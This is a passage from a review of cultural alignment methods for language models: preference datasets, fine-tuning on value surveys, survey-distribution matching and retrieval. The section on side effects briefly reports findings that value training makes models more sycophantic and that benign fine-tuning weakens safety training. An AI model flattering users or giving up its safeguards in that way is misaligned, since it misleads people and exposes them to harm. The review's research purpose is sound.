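| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 | 6.44 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 | 3.81 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 | 2.63 | 3.31 | 3.61 |

The general preferences come from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. In Chinese, UltraFeedback had slightly more pairs than CARE but produced much smaller gains, and two models got worse, so cultural content clearly mattered there. In Arabic, where UltraFeedback had three times as many pairs, it produced about three quarters of CARE's average gain. Some of the apparent cultural improvement may therefore be a general improvement in answering questions.

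DPO on CARE raised the scores of all four models in all three languages, though Mistral gained only 0.01 in Japanese. SFT lowered the score in seven of the twelve cases. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that people's preferences are more useful than example answers written by people. However, training on general instructions lowered scores similarly, so the cultural answers probably weren't the cause. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also at least 14 times as high for SFT as for DPO, so SFT may simply have moved the models further from a state in which they already worked well.

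The paper also concludes that models that start with more cultural knowledge benefit more. Mistral, the weakest model, gained least in every language, which fits this conclusion, but Llama started almost as low in Chinese and gained most in every language. A model can start with a low score because it lacks the knowledge or because it has the knowledge but answers badly, and preference tuning should help more in the second case.

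The trained models also did better on most of the BLEnD questions and on Include, a set of regional exam questions, but not on Include's Arabic part. With the number of pairs held constant, Llama learned more about Chinese and Arab culture from a mixture of local and foreign pairs than from local pairs alone. Contrast may help a model learn which customs belong to which place.

Similar datasets are still scarce. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) notes that IndoPref, a set of comparisons written by Indonesians, mainly concerns whether answers sound natural and are of good quality. The paper also describes large-scale preference tuning for culture, especially Arab culture, as underexplored.

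### Preferences within a country

CARE looks for answers that most people in a culture would accept. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where people in the same country want different answers. In one example, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model offers them four secular replies, their choices can't reveal this difference.

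To find out how common the problem is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with a difficult conversation or a present for a niece. For most requests, the replies differed along one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, traditional versus secular-rational values or survival versus self-expression values.

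On these axes, people's choices varied widely within each country but differed little between countries. This is a problem for training one model per nation, at least for everyday requests. In English, nearly all of the 21 models gave secular, self-expressive replies, which covered the preferences of only 41 percent of people. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

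Most preference datasets are built by running a model several times and letting people choose among its replies. When Zhang and colleagues did this, only 15 percent of the sets of four replies included a traditional one. They then asked the model to write all four replies at once and to make them "represent diverse values", which raised the figure to 60 percent. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

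One experiment tested whether the added variety helps training. All the requests came from PRISM, an earlier dataset of conversations about values, but GPT-4o chose between the replies instead of people, always picking the one that better expressed a chosen value. The table shows how often GPT-4o then judged that the trained Llama-3.3-70B expressed that value more strongly than the original model did. A result near 50 percent means training had no effect.

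| Value to learn (SFT, then DPO) | One model, separate runs | Replies from 21 models | One model, four diverse replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Using replies from 21 models hardly helped, because the models were so similar. Asking one model for varied replies helped a great deal, even for secular-rational values, which the models already favoured. Since GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, the win rates measure how well a model learned to match GPT-4o's judgements of traditional values. The results still show that the choice of replies limits what training can achieve, but real people's choices are less consistent and would probably be harder to learn.

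The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. People compared four replies at a time, and in the first turn of each conversation, three of the four came from the method. They also explained their choice in 44 percent of comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see whether a group is divided or broadly agrees. The PRISM dataset has 27,172 comparisons, almost all in English, and only one person judged each prompt.

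The training experiments don't use this dataset, so they support Zhang and colleagues' collection method but don't measure how much a model would gain from the data. The dataset also records what people like to read rather than what is true of their culture, so an Italian's preference for a warm, religious reply provides no information about Italian funerals.

### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge

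Fine-tuning could improve a model's cultural answers by teaching it new facts, or by making it use facts from pretraining that it wouldn't otherwise mention. A few thousand examples may be enough to make a model mention that Japanese restaurants don't expect tips, if it learned this in pretraining. But if the pretraining data didn't cover a small community's customs, fine-tuning has to teach each one.

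Research on general rather than cultural knowledge suggests that fine-tuning is poor at adding facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues trained models to answer factual questions from memory and varied the share of examples containing facts the models didn't know. The models learned these examples much more slowly than those that matched what they already knew. Their tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts, rose in proportion to how many of the unfamiliar examples they learned. The researchers concluded that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it more efficiently.

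*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts, which may explain some of these errors. For instance, a model that has just learned about returned tips in Japan might start mentioning them in advice about Portugal. Nobody has shown that this happens with CultureBank, and Shi and colleagues didn't test whether false claims became more common. But training on the records eight times gives a model many chances to memorise unfamiliar ones.

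*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) also provides direct evidence that models contain more cultural knowledge than their answers usually show. Its opening example is the colour of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

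The researchers measured this gap with questions that had one American answer and one local answer. They asked each question in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali without naming a country, then in English with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Naming the country usually raised the share of local answers by more than 10 percentage points. The gap was 35 points for Gemma2-9B and 22 for the larger Gemma2-27B. Adding one local word, such as the name of a dish, closed much of the gap.

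They also brought out local answers without mentioning the country at all. They recorded the numbers inside Gemma2-9B as it processed prompts with and without the sentence about the country, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the difference to the model's internal numbers as it answered, a technique called steering, had these effects:

| Questions about | Local answers, no country named | With steering | Country named |
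|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| First names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Customs and daily life (CulturalBench) | 75% | 77% | 86% |

Steering leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so the facts about Turkish cities must already have been in the model. However, the effect was large for cities and names, which appear all over the web, and small for the customs in CulturalBench. The questions also offered only two options, so guessing would get half of them right. To check whether steering merely made the model avoid American answers, Veselovsky and colleagues added options from other countries and found a similar improvement. They didn't test fine-tuning.

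The CultureBank results probably reflect better use of existing knowledge too. Shi and colleagues describe most of the test records as different in kind from the training records. A model can't learn how Rwandans greet each other from a record about Icelandic parents letting babies nap outdoors, so a model that improves on customs it hasn't trained on must be drawing on what it already knew or answering in a style that GPT-4's scoring favours. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the models remembered the 9,402 records they trained on.

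An experiment in CARE suggests that this approach has limits. Guo and colleagues tested both the ordinary models and Swallow versions, which other researchers had trained further on large amounts of Japanese text. The scores below are for Japanese questions, out of 10.

| Model | Original | DPO on CARE only | More Japanese text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.63 | 3.11 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
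| Gemma2-9B | 5.09 | 5.28 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.34 | 2.35 | 3.41 | 3.81 |

The extra text improved the models far more than CARE's preferences did. It probably taught them facts about Japan, but it also improved their Japanese, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. Preference tuning after the extra text added a little more. Mistral gained almost nothing from the preferences without the extra text but 0.4 points with it, which suggests that the model needed that training before it could benefit from the preferences.

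Language ability may also be the bottleneck in Arabic. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned several models on Arabic material, including Palm, the collection written by native speakers. Only training aimed at general language ability changed scores on AraDiCE, a test of cultural commonsense, while the two cultural training sets had no effect. ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B, two models built for Arabic, started with higher scores and got worse in most combinations of training set and test. The paper suggests they already had much of the knowledge in the training data.

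### Losses of general ability

Training a model on new material can make it worse at what it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. With careful settings, cultural fine-tuning seems to cause little forgetting on standard tests. Guo and colleagues gave Llama3.1-8B a set of exam questions covering many subjects, before and after DPO on CARE. Its English score stayed at about 69 percent whichever culture's preferences it was trained on. Its scores rose by 0.1 points in Arabic and 1.4 in Japanese, and fell by 0.3 in Chinese. *CultureVLM* (2025), which used cultural material from over 100 countries to train models that handle both images and text, likewise found little effect on two general tests of questions about images.

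These tests cover only a small part of what people use models for. *CapTrack* (2026) reviews research on forgetting and finds that most studies concentrate on factual knowledge and measure few of the abilities that matter in practice. A model could keep its exam score but become worse at following instructions or holding a conversation. The drop in Mixtral's CultureNLI score after DPO shows that even a closely related skill can suffer.

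Less careful settings can degrade a model's answers. When Zhang and colleagues used DPO to make Llama-3.3-70B favour self-expression values with *β* at 0.05, it began writing out "1, 2, 3" or repeating itself at the end of its answers. They fixed this by raising *β* to 0.2. They had similar trouble with GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers and training reinforces those that score above average. When training did too little to keep them close to the original model, some models learned to answer "no" to almost everything.

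Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers more alike. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that cultural fine-tuning brought every model tested closer to the target groups, raising alignment scores by 1.7 (Gemma-2) to 11.9 (Mistral), but substantially reduced the diversity of the models' answers. The paper suggests that the models may have settled on each group's dominant response without understanding the culture any better. Such a model could give every Jordanian who asks about marriage the majority's view and still score higher on a test that compares only average answers.

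## Fine-tuning on value surveys

Surveys such as the World Values Survey (WVS) already contain the views of a large sample of people in each country, which a preference dataset has to collect from scratch. But the WVS is awkward to train on because it has only a few hundred questions, and an answer such as "strongly agree" comes without reasons, context or advice. Researchers have therefore used language models to generate more text from survey answers, first by rewording the questions and later by simulating conversations about them.

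### CultureLLM

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) uses 50 hand-picked questions from the World Values Survey (WVS). The questions cover seven topics, including religion, migration and security, and were chosen because a model could answer them clearly. *CultureLLM* pairs each question with a population's answer. On whether men make better political leaders than women, for example, the answer is "strongly agree" for Arabic culture and "disagree" for English-speaking culture.

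The researchers used language to distinguish cultures. The Arabic answers are averages for Jordan and Iraq, and the Spanish answers are averages for Mexico and Argentina, so the Spanish data includes no answers from Spain.

Fifty examples are too few for fine-tuning, so GPT-4 reworded each question while the answer stayed the same. Software dropped any rewording whose meaning was too far from the original. GPT-4 then suggested synonyms for some words, and the software swapped them in and checked the meaning again. Each of the 50 questions produced five rewordings, and each rewording produced two variants, which gave 500 new questions.

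The check doesn't catch every change of meaning. One survey statement is about making one's parents proud, but a published variant is about bringing them "vanity" and keeps the original answer. Such errors are probably uncommon, since fifty people who had studied English compared 100 pairs of questions and rated their similarity at 4.6 out of 5 on average. More fundamentally, rewording adds no information about a culture, so the model learns from only 50 answers however many versions it sees.

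Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 separately for nine cultures, at a cost of about $6 per model. They also trained one joint model, CultureLLM-One, on all nine sets of answers, with a line in each prompt specifying the culture. The training text for all these models was in English. Models trained on translations into the local languages did worse.

In the main tests, the models classified 68,607 texts in nine languages, for example by whether they contained hate speech, offensive language or spam. The usual measure was F1, which combines the share of such texts that a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. On average, the nine separate models scored 8.1 percent higher than GPT-3.5, 9.5 percent higher than Google's Gemini Pro, and about as high as GPT-4. Adding Wikipedia information about the culture to GPT-3.5's prompt made almost no difference. The joint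 model scored only a little over 4 percent higher than GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because data from different cultures interfere with each other in a single model.

To explain why 50 opinions about parents, politics and religion should help a model recognise spam, the researchers cite a psychological theory that people's behaviour is consistent with their attitudes. But one of their own experiments suggests another explanation. Training on the 50 original questions alone helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Adding up to 500 reworded copies, which contain no new opinions, improved most of the results, while 1,000 copies made them worse again. In the published examples, GPT-3.5 often discusses several perspectives or declines to judge a sentence without its context, whereas CultureLLM answers directly. A more direct model would probably score better on these tests whichever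 culture's opinions it had learned.

Li and colleagues also had CultureLLM and GPT-3.5 give free-text answers to 65 questions written by GPT-4, and used Gemini Pro to judge the answers. Gemini judged CultureLLM's answers better for all of the nine cultures except Turkish. The lead was largest for Korean, where the classification tests had found no clear improvement, but Gemini's judgements don't establish that Koreans would recognise the answers as their own.

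### CulturePark

Three of the same researchers then tried role play. In *CulturePark*, Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 play both sides of a conversation. One character, Lily, comes from an English-speaking culture and talks to someone from another culture, such as Abdul, who is Arab. Each conversation starts from one of 4,100 items from the WVS and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. The prompt includes the survey answer for Abdul's culture and an instruction to keep to it, because without this instruction GPT-3.5 gave him opinions that contradicted those of Arab respondents. To keep the characters from repeating themselves, the researchers also prompt them to say whether they agree, or whether anything else in their culture is relevant to the topic.

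In a conversation about making one's parents proud, Abdul equates his parents' happiness with his own success, while Lily wants to balance family expectations with her own happiness. GPT-4 extracted general statements about Arabs from what Abdul said. The researchers removed statements that were irrelevant to the question or contradicted the survey, grouped similar ones and kept one from each group. This gave them 41,000 training examples for eight cultures. About 60 percent concern beliefs, 30 percent norms and 11 percent customs.

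Only the starting answer comes from Arab respondents. GPT-3.5 generated Abdul's reasons to imitate what an Arab might say, and comparing them with the survey can't show whether they are typical.

The researchers fine-tuned a separate GPT-3.5 model for each culture and tested the models on classification tasks like CultureLLM's. The table shows average F1 scores (on a scale of 0 to 1) for four cultures as the researchers added each step of the process.

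| Model | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 before training | 0.370 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.593 |
| Trained on all extracted statements | 0.451 | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.594 |
| Irrelevant and contradictory statements removed | 0.486 | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.604 |
| Near-duplicates removed too | 0.514 | 0.644 | 0.692 | 0.603 |

The final models beat GPT-4 in five of the eight cultures and came close in the others. They also beat versions of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had trained on CultureBank, scoring 0.735 against 0.642 on Arabic offensive language and 0.640 against 0.522 on Korean hate speech. On two other tests, they led by less than 0.02.

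The conversations seem to contribute something beyond extra text. In Chinese, Korean and Turkish, models trained on them did better than models trained on lists of reasons that GPT-4 had written in support of survey answers. Still, these tests share CultureLLM's weakness. The final Chinese score averages 0.530 for detecting bias and 0.854 for detecting spam, which has little to do with Chinese values.

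A small study tested cultural knowledge more directly by having 24 participants talk to either a CulturePark model or GPT-4 about one of six cultures, then take a test based on Hofstede's 24 questions. CulturePark users came closer to the correct scores, with an average distance of 176, compared with 216 for GPT-4 users. They also rated the experience higher, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.0, and many participants found GPT-4 vague. But only two people used each model for each culture, so differences between participants could explain the result.

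### Majority answers and full distributions

CultureLLM gives the model one answer per question for each culture, as though everyone in that culture gave the same answer. Suppose 60 percent of a population agree with a statement and 40 percent disagree, and let *p* be the probability that the model answers "agree". If every training example contains the majority's answer, the loss is −log *p*, which keeps falling as *p* rises, so training pushes *p* towards 100 percent.

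Researchers can instead train on the full distribution. One suitable loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the population's:

0.6 log(0.6/*p*) + 0.4 log(0.4/(1 − *p*)).

It is zero when *p* is 0.6 and positive everywhere else.

| Model's probability of "agree" | Loss with the majority answer | Loss with the full distribution |
|---|---|---|
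| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.18 |

Training on individual people's answers, of which 60 in every hundred are "agree" and 40 are "disagree", has the same target. The average loss is −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability of "agree", and this is also lowest at *p* = 0.6.

A model that reaches 60 percent can describe the population's opinion correctly, but that doesn't make it a good adviser. If it answered at random in those proportions, it could give two people with the same problem opposite advice.

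In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models to predict the full distribution of survey answers. Given a country's name and a question with lettered options, each model assigns a probability to each letter. Training reduces the KL divergence between these probabilities and the shares of people who chose each option. They trained the models on answers to 150 WVS questions from 46 countries and tested them on other questions and countries.

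These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where 1 means identical distributions. For the last column, the researchers replaced the country in each test question with another country chosen at random.

| Test | Before training | After training | After training, random country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
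| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |

New questions were harder than new countries. The trained model also did nearly as well when answering for the wrong country (last column). Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how survey answers are usually distributed, and much less from learning how countries differ. Some similarity between the right-country and wrong-country scores is legitimate, since many countries answer alike. Training did make the models somewhat more sensitive to the country. Across all seven models, naming a random country lowered the score by 0.026 on average after training, compared with 0.005 before.

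The improvement carried over to a different survey, with Llama's score rising from 0.617 to 0.767 on Pew questions about ten countries from the training data. On familiar questions about African countries, Llama scored 0.809 instead of 0.881 when fine-tuned with cross-entropy, the loss normally used. The two losses are equivalent if both use the full distribution of answers, so the cross-entropy version presumably used a single answer as its target.

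Even after training, the models' predictions varied less between countries than people's answers did, and Cao and colleagues advise against using such models to simulate surveys for now. The trained models also only predict how a population would answer a survey question. The experiments don't show whether the same training would change a chatbot's ordinary replies.

Matching a distribution also requires a suitable reward. In one experiment, Ziaei rewarded Qwen-3.5-9B for each answer according to how many people in the country had given it. In the 60 percent example, a model that agrees with probability *p* earns 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) on average. A model that matches the population earns 0.52, while one that always agrees earns 0.60, so the reward favours the majority answer even though Ziaei built it from the full distribution. Qwen's accuracy rose from 38.4 to 47.5 percent, but its answers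 became less varied, with their standard deviation falling from 73 to 21 percent of that of people's answers.

Ziaei also trained Tulu-3-70B, an open model, with DPO on individual WVS answers from twelve countries. Its accuracy rose from 49.7 to 57.9 percent, but the spread of its answers fell from 64 to 50 percent of people's. The loss was very uneven:

| Country | Answers predicted exactly | Human spread retained |
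|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 53.5% | 87% |
| United States | 53.1% | 73% |
| China | 53.9% | 60% |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 25% |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 11% |

The model was more accurate for Nigeria than for Britain, yet it predicted nearly identical answers for the Nigerians in the sample. One question had respondents rate how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, although the Kenyan average was 3.44. GPT-4o did the same without being trained on survey data, which suggests that the general training of chatbots already favours this answer.

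Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model predicts one answer per person from a description of about 60 words. Ziaei estimates that the best possible predictor would keep about 31 percent of the spread in people's answers on average. Predictions for Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria kept less than that. Much of the narrowing also happened before the survey training. The original Llama model behind Tulu gave answers with 122 percent of the spread of people's answers, and ordinary instruction training cut this to 59 percent.

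Making the trained model's output more random raised the spread only from 50 to 51 percent. Taking 5 percent of the answers from an untrained model raised it from 51 to 62 percent on a separate test set, but Nigeria still reached only 36 percent.

### Adding narratives to survey answers

If CultureLLM's training teaches a population's values, the Korean version should judge Korean texts better than the Turkish or German version. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this using the same survey data and offensive-language tests as CultureLLM, but with newer open models and the addition of Greek, for a total of ten cultures.

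Survey training raised the average F1 score of the base Llama-3.1-8B by 3.4 points but lowered that of the instruction-tuned version by 2.0. Both models gave fewer unusable answers, such as nonsense or replies that ignored the question, with the share falling from 21 to 11 percent for the instruction-tuned version. The researchers conclude that the training improved the models' ability to follow instructions, but not necessarily their understanding of cultural values. This supports the suspicion that CultureLLM's gains came partly from more direct answers.

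To measure whether the ten models had stayed culturally distinct, Adilazuarda and colleagues tested every model on every culture's texts. If the Korean model scored 36 on Korean texts, for example, and the best of the ten scored 45, the ratio for Korean would be 36/45, or 0.8. The distinctiveness score, C-DIST, is the average of these ratios, and it equals 1 if each culture's own model scores highest on that culture's texts. The instruction-trained Llama models scored 0.76. A culture's own model often did worse on that culture's texts than a model trained on another culture's values.

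The researchers then added narrative text, using Wikipedia articles on each region's history and customs and NormAd's short stories about etiquette. They also tested factual knowledge with MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects such as biology and mathematics.

| Model | Training data | C-DIST | Offensive language (F1) | MMLU (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Survey | 0.76 | 29.6 | 42.8 |
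| | Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 31.2 | 49.0 |
| | Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 40.9 | 50.4 |
| | All three | 0.76 | 38.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Survey | 0.81 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| | Survey and Wikipedia | 0.80 | 37.3 | 47.1 |
| | Survey and NormAd | 0.83 | 40.0 | 55.2 |
| | All three | 0.73 | 37.9 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Survey | 0.92 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| | Survey and Wikipedia | 0.90 | 46.0 | 68.2 |
| | Survey and NormAd | 0.94 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
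| | All three | 0.86 | 44.1 | 67.3 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that narratives consistently make the models more distinct. The figures support this only for the survey combined with NormAd, and for Gemma and Qwen the increase was just 0.02. Using all three sources made both models less distinct than using the survey alone. The large gain for Llama may simply come from practice at a similar task, since NormAd's stories are about whether somebody behaved acceptably, which resembles judging whether a text is offensive.

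The effect on factual knowledge is also hard to interpret. Survey training lowered the instruction-trained Llama's MMLU score from 45.4 to 42.8, although the paper's text describes this as an improvement. For the basic Llama, which started at 35.1, training on Turkish answers lowered the score to 19.7 and training on Bengali answers raised it to 48.7. Answers to 50 questions about values can't add that much factual knowledge, so the changes probably depend largely on whether the model replies in the required format. This probably also explains why training on NormAd without the survey lowered Gemma's score to 8.1, far below the roughly 25 expected from guessing.

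### From survey answers to behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on value surveys helps a person seeking advice only if it changes more than the model's survey answers. CultureLLM justifies using surveys with research that found attitudes and behaviour to be consistent. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite research that found gaps between the two and argue that surveys may therefore be insufficient for tasks that require a change in behaviour.

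Models show gaps between their stated values and their choices even without survey training. *Knowing But Not Doing* compared ten leading models' answers to a values questionnaire with their choices in everyday dilemmas. The average correlation was low, at 0.32, but it was also low for the 47 people who did both tasks, at 0.41. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini's stated values mostly matched the actions it chose in twelve countries, with larger gaps for a few values such as independence. When giving advice, models sometimes state a socially desirable value and then don't follow it in their reply. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tries to detect and correct this.

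In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on survey ratings changes later judgements. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, achievement and conformity. Three open models first rated how much each statement motivated them, from 1 to 6. For each value, the researchers then changed its ratings to 1, left the others as they were, and fine-tuned the model on the result. For comparison, they trained a version on the original ratings.

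The training clearly changed the models' survey answers. Ratings of new statements about the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings for other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6.

The test of moral judgement used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the writer. If the probability of that verdict rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the probability of the opposite verdict falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the two changes add up to a score of 20 percent. A complete reversal would score 200 percent, and shifts towards a neutral verdict count half.

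| Value lowered | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10.6% | 12.4% | 60.7% |
| Self-direction | 12.5% | 25.6% | 8.7% |
| Benevolence | 3.5% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Power | −0.9% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Conformity | −3.6% | −2.4% | −3.0% |
| Average over seven values | 5.1% | 10.6% | 18.5% |

Most of the shifts are in the expected direction but modest, and for conformity they go slightly the wrong way in all three models. Nie and colleagues found that three quarters of their conformity statements used words such as "obey", "follow" and "rules". When GPT-4o rewrote the statements to describe active choices, all three models had positive scores, between 2.0 and 3.6 percent. Rewriting the statements about universalism, which is concern for all people and nature, in the opposite way lowered Qwen's score from 14.6 to −11.8 percent. The wording of a survey item can therefore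 determine whether training on it affects behaviour, and the WVS items were not written for training models.

The researchers also had the models play text-based games that reward reaching goals but track harmful acts along the way. Lowering the achievement value reduced both game scores and harmful acts for all three models. Lowering the power value had mixed effects, although it might seem the more obvious way to reduce harm.

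These experiments show that survey training can affect more than a model's survey answers. They don't show how a model trained on Jordanian answers would advise a Jordanian, because the ratings were artificial and didn't come from people in any country. The models also chose between fixed options, and Nie and colleagues leave open-ended advice to future work.

### Side effects on safety

Training a model to express one value can change other behaviour. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train eight open models on 15 traits, including empathy, honesty and deception. Training on positive traits made the models safer, but training on any trait made them more validating and sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear. Training on one trait also brought out related traits, and sometimes contrasting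 ones. The 15 traits describe a chatbot's manner rather than a nation's values, so training on survey data may have different effects.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training even when the data contain nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attempts to obtain harmful answers from Llama-2 and Mistral succeeded more often after the models were trained on mathematics, sentiment classification or computer code. Fine-tuning on survey questions, which look just as harmless, may carry the same risk.

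Cultural training can also make a model safer when it is designed to. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise, and Safe* (2026) describes preference data on sensitive topics in 11 cultures. Training on this data reduced Mistral-7B's rate of culturally harmful answers from 72 to 3 percent. The preferred answers in the dataset are the less harmful ones, whereas survey training teaches a model to reproduce whatever the population said.

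The difference matters for questions such as the one about political leaders. CultureLLM's Arabic version learns to agree strongly that men make better political leaders, and it may apply that view when an employer asks for help choosing a manager. Li and colleagues checked CultureLLM for side effects on reasoning and mathematics and found little harm, but those tests wouldn't reveal discrimination. A more relevant test would compare the model's responses to the same job application under a man's name and a woman's name, before and after survey training.

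## Retrieving cultural information when a question is asked

Retrieval-based grounding adds passages to a model's input and, unlike fine-tuning, does not change its parameters, so a developer can correct a wrong record without retraining the model. The passages may come from a curated collection, the web or survey data. Producing an answer takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them usually carries through to the answer.

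### From the question to the answer

Suppose a user writes, "My colleague Yuki has invited me to dinner. What should I bring?" The system first has to determine which culture is relevant. The name suggests Japan, but Yuki may have grown up in São Paulo, and the user hasn't said where the dinner is. If the system picks Japan, it can give advice about Japanese hosts for a dinner with Brazilian ones, even if every later step works correctly. Language is an equally weak clue, since a question in Arabic could come from any of 22 Arab countries or from somewhere else, such as Paris. Asking the user is often the safest solution.

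A wrong guess about a user's culture can do more harm in medical advice than in advice about dinner. *CCBENCH* (2026) tests models on health questions that only hint at the user's cultural norms. The norms come from health profiles of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese) and include how people look after their health and which systems of care they trust. A model that picks up these hints can give more useful advice, but it also risks stereotyping patients, as Zhou and colleagues warn.

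Next, the system turns the message into a search query. "Dinner guest gift Japan" would work better than the user's own words, which include neither "gift" nor "Japan". A norm is harder to search for when the user doesn't know it is relevant. Zhang and colleagues, who built NORMCRAFT, give the example of a request for sunscreen advice in a place where people also have expectations about clothing. A search for "sunscreen" probably won't find those expectations.

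The software then ranks the passages in its collection. Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7*, describe a system that gives each passage two scores. The keyword score measures how many words the passage shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. The semantic score compares the meanings of the two texts, so a passage about presents can match a question about gifts. The system combines them as

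score = (0.4 × keyword score + 0.6 × semantic score) × (1 + region bonus),

where the bonus is 0.3 if the passage mentions the region and 0 if it doesn't. The scores below are invented, for a question about what to bring to a dinner in Japan.

| Passage | Keyword | Semantic | Bonus | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts for hosts in Japan | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| Gifts for hosts in the United States | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
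| Restaurants in Japan | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.68 |
| Gifts for hosts in Osaka, without the word "Japan" | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.62 |

The bonus puts the right passage first, but it also ranks a passage about restaurants above a useful one about Osaka. Tekanlou and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus may fail when a text doesn't name the region, and that it rewards a text for its location more than its content.

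Their system places the five highest-ranked passages directly above the question. If the search returns nothing, the model answers from its training alone. However, a search that ranks every passage will return five even when none are relevant, so the model may get five useless passages instead of none. Some systems therefore have a model check each passage for relevance first. The language of the added text can also matter. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* found that adding model-written chains of cultural knowledge helped smaller models most when the chains were in English.

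Finally, the model writes its answer, and it may ignore a good passage or follow a bad one. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on questions from CultureBank. Without retrieval, 81 percent of its answers included at least one point that matched the relevant CultureBank record. When the researchers added the three closest entries from a collection of 2,016 norms, the share fell to 45 percent with keyword search and 50 percent with semantic search. The norms came from sources other than CultureBank, so they probably didn't cover many of the practices in the questions, and the model may have written about the norms it was given instead. On SafeWorld, another set of cultural questions, the share fell only slightly, from 52 percent to 51 percent with keyword search and 49 percent with semantic search.

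### How the losses multiply

Suppose a collection contains 60 percent of the facts that users need, the search finds 80 percent of those, and the model correctly uses 90 percent of the facts it receives. Retrieval then supplies the right fact for

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432,

or about 43 percent of questions. With these assumed rates, a perfect search would raise the share to 54 percent, while a complete collection would raise it to 72 percent. If the system also picks the wrong culture for one question in ten, the share drops to 39 percent.

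The model may answer some of the other 57 percent of questions correctly by itself, unless an irrelevant passage misleads it. The table compares a culture on which the model alone answers 60 percent of questions correctly with one on which it answers 95 percent correctly. In the last column, irrelevant passages cause the model to give wrong answers to one in five of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly by itself.

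| Culture | Model alone | With retrieval, no harm | With retrieval, one in five spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less familiar | 60% | 77% | 70% |
| Very familiar | 95% | 97% | 86% |
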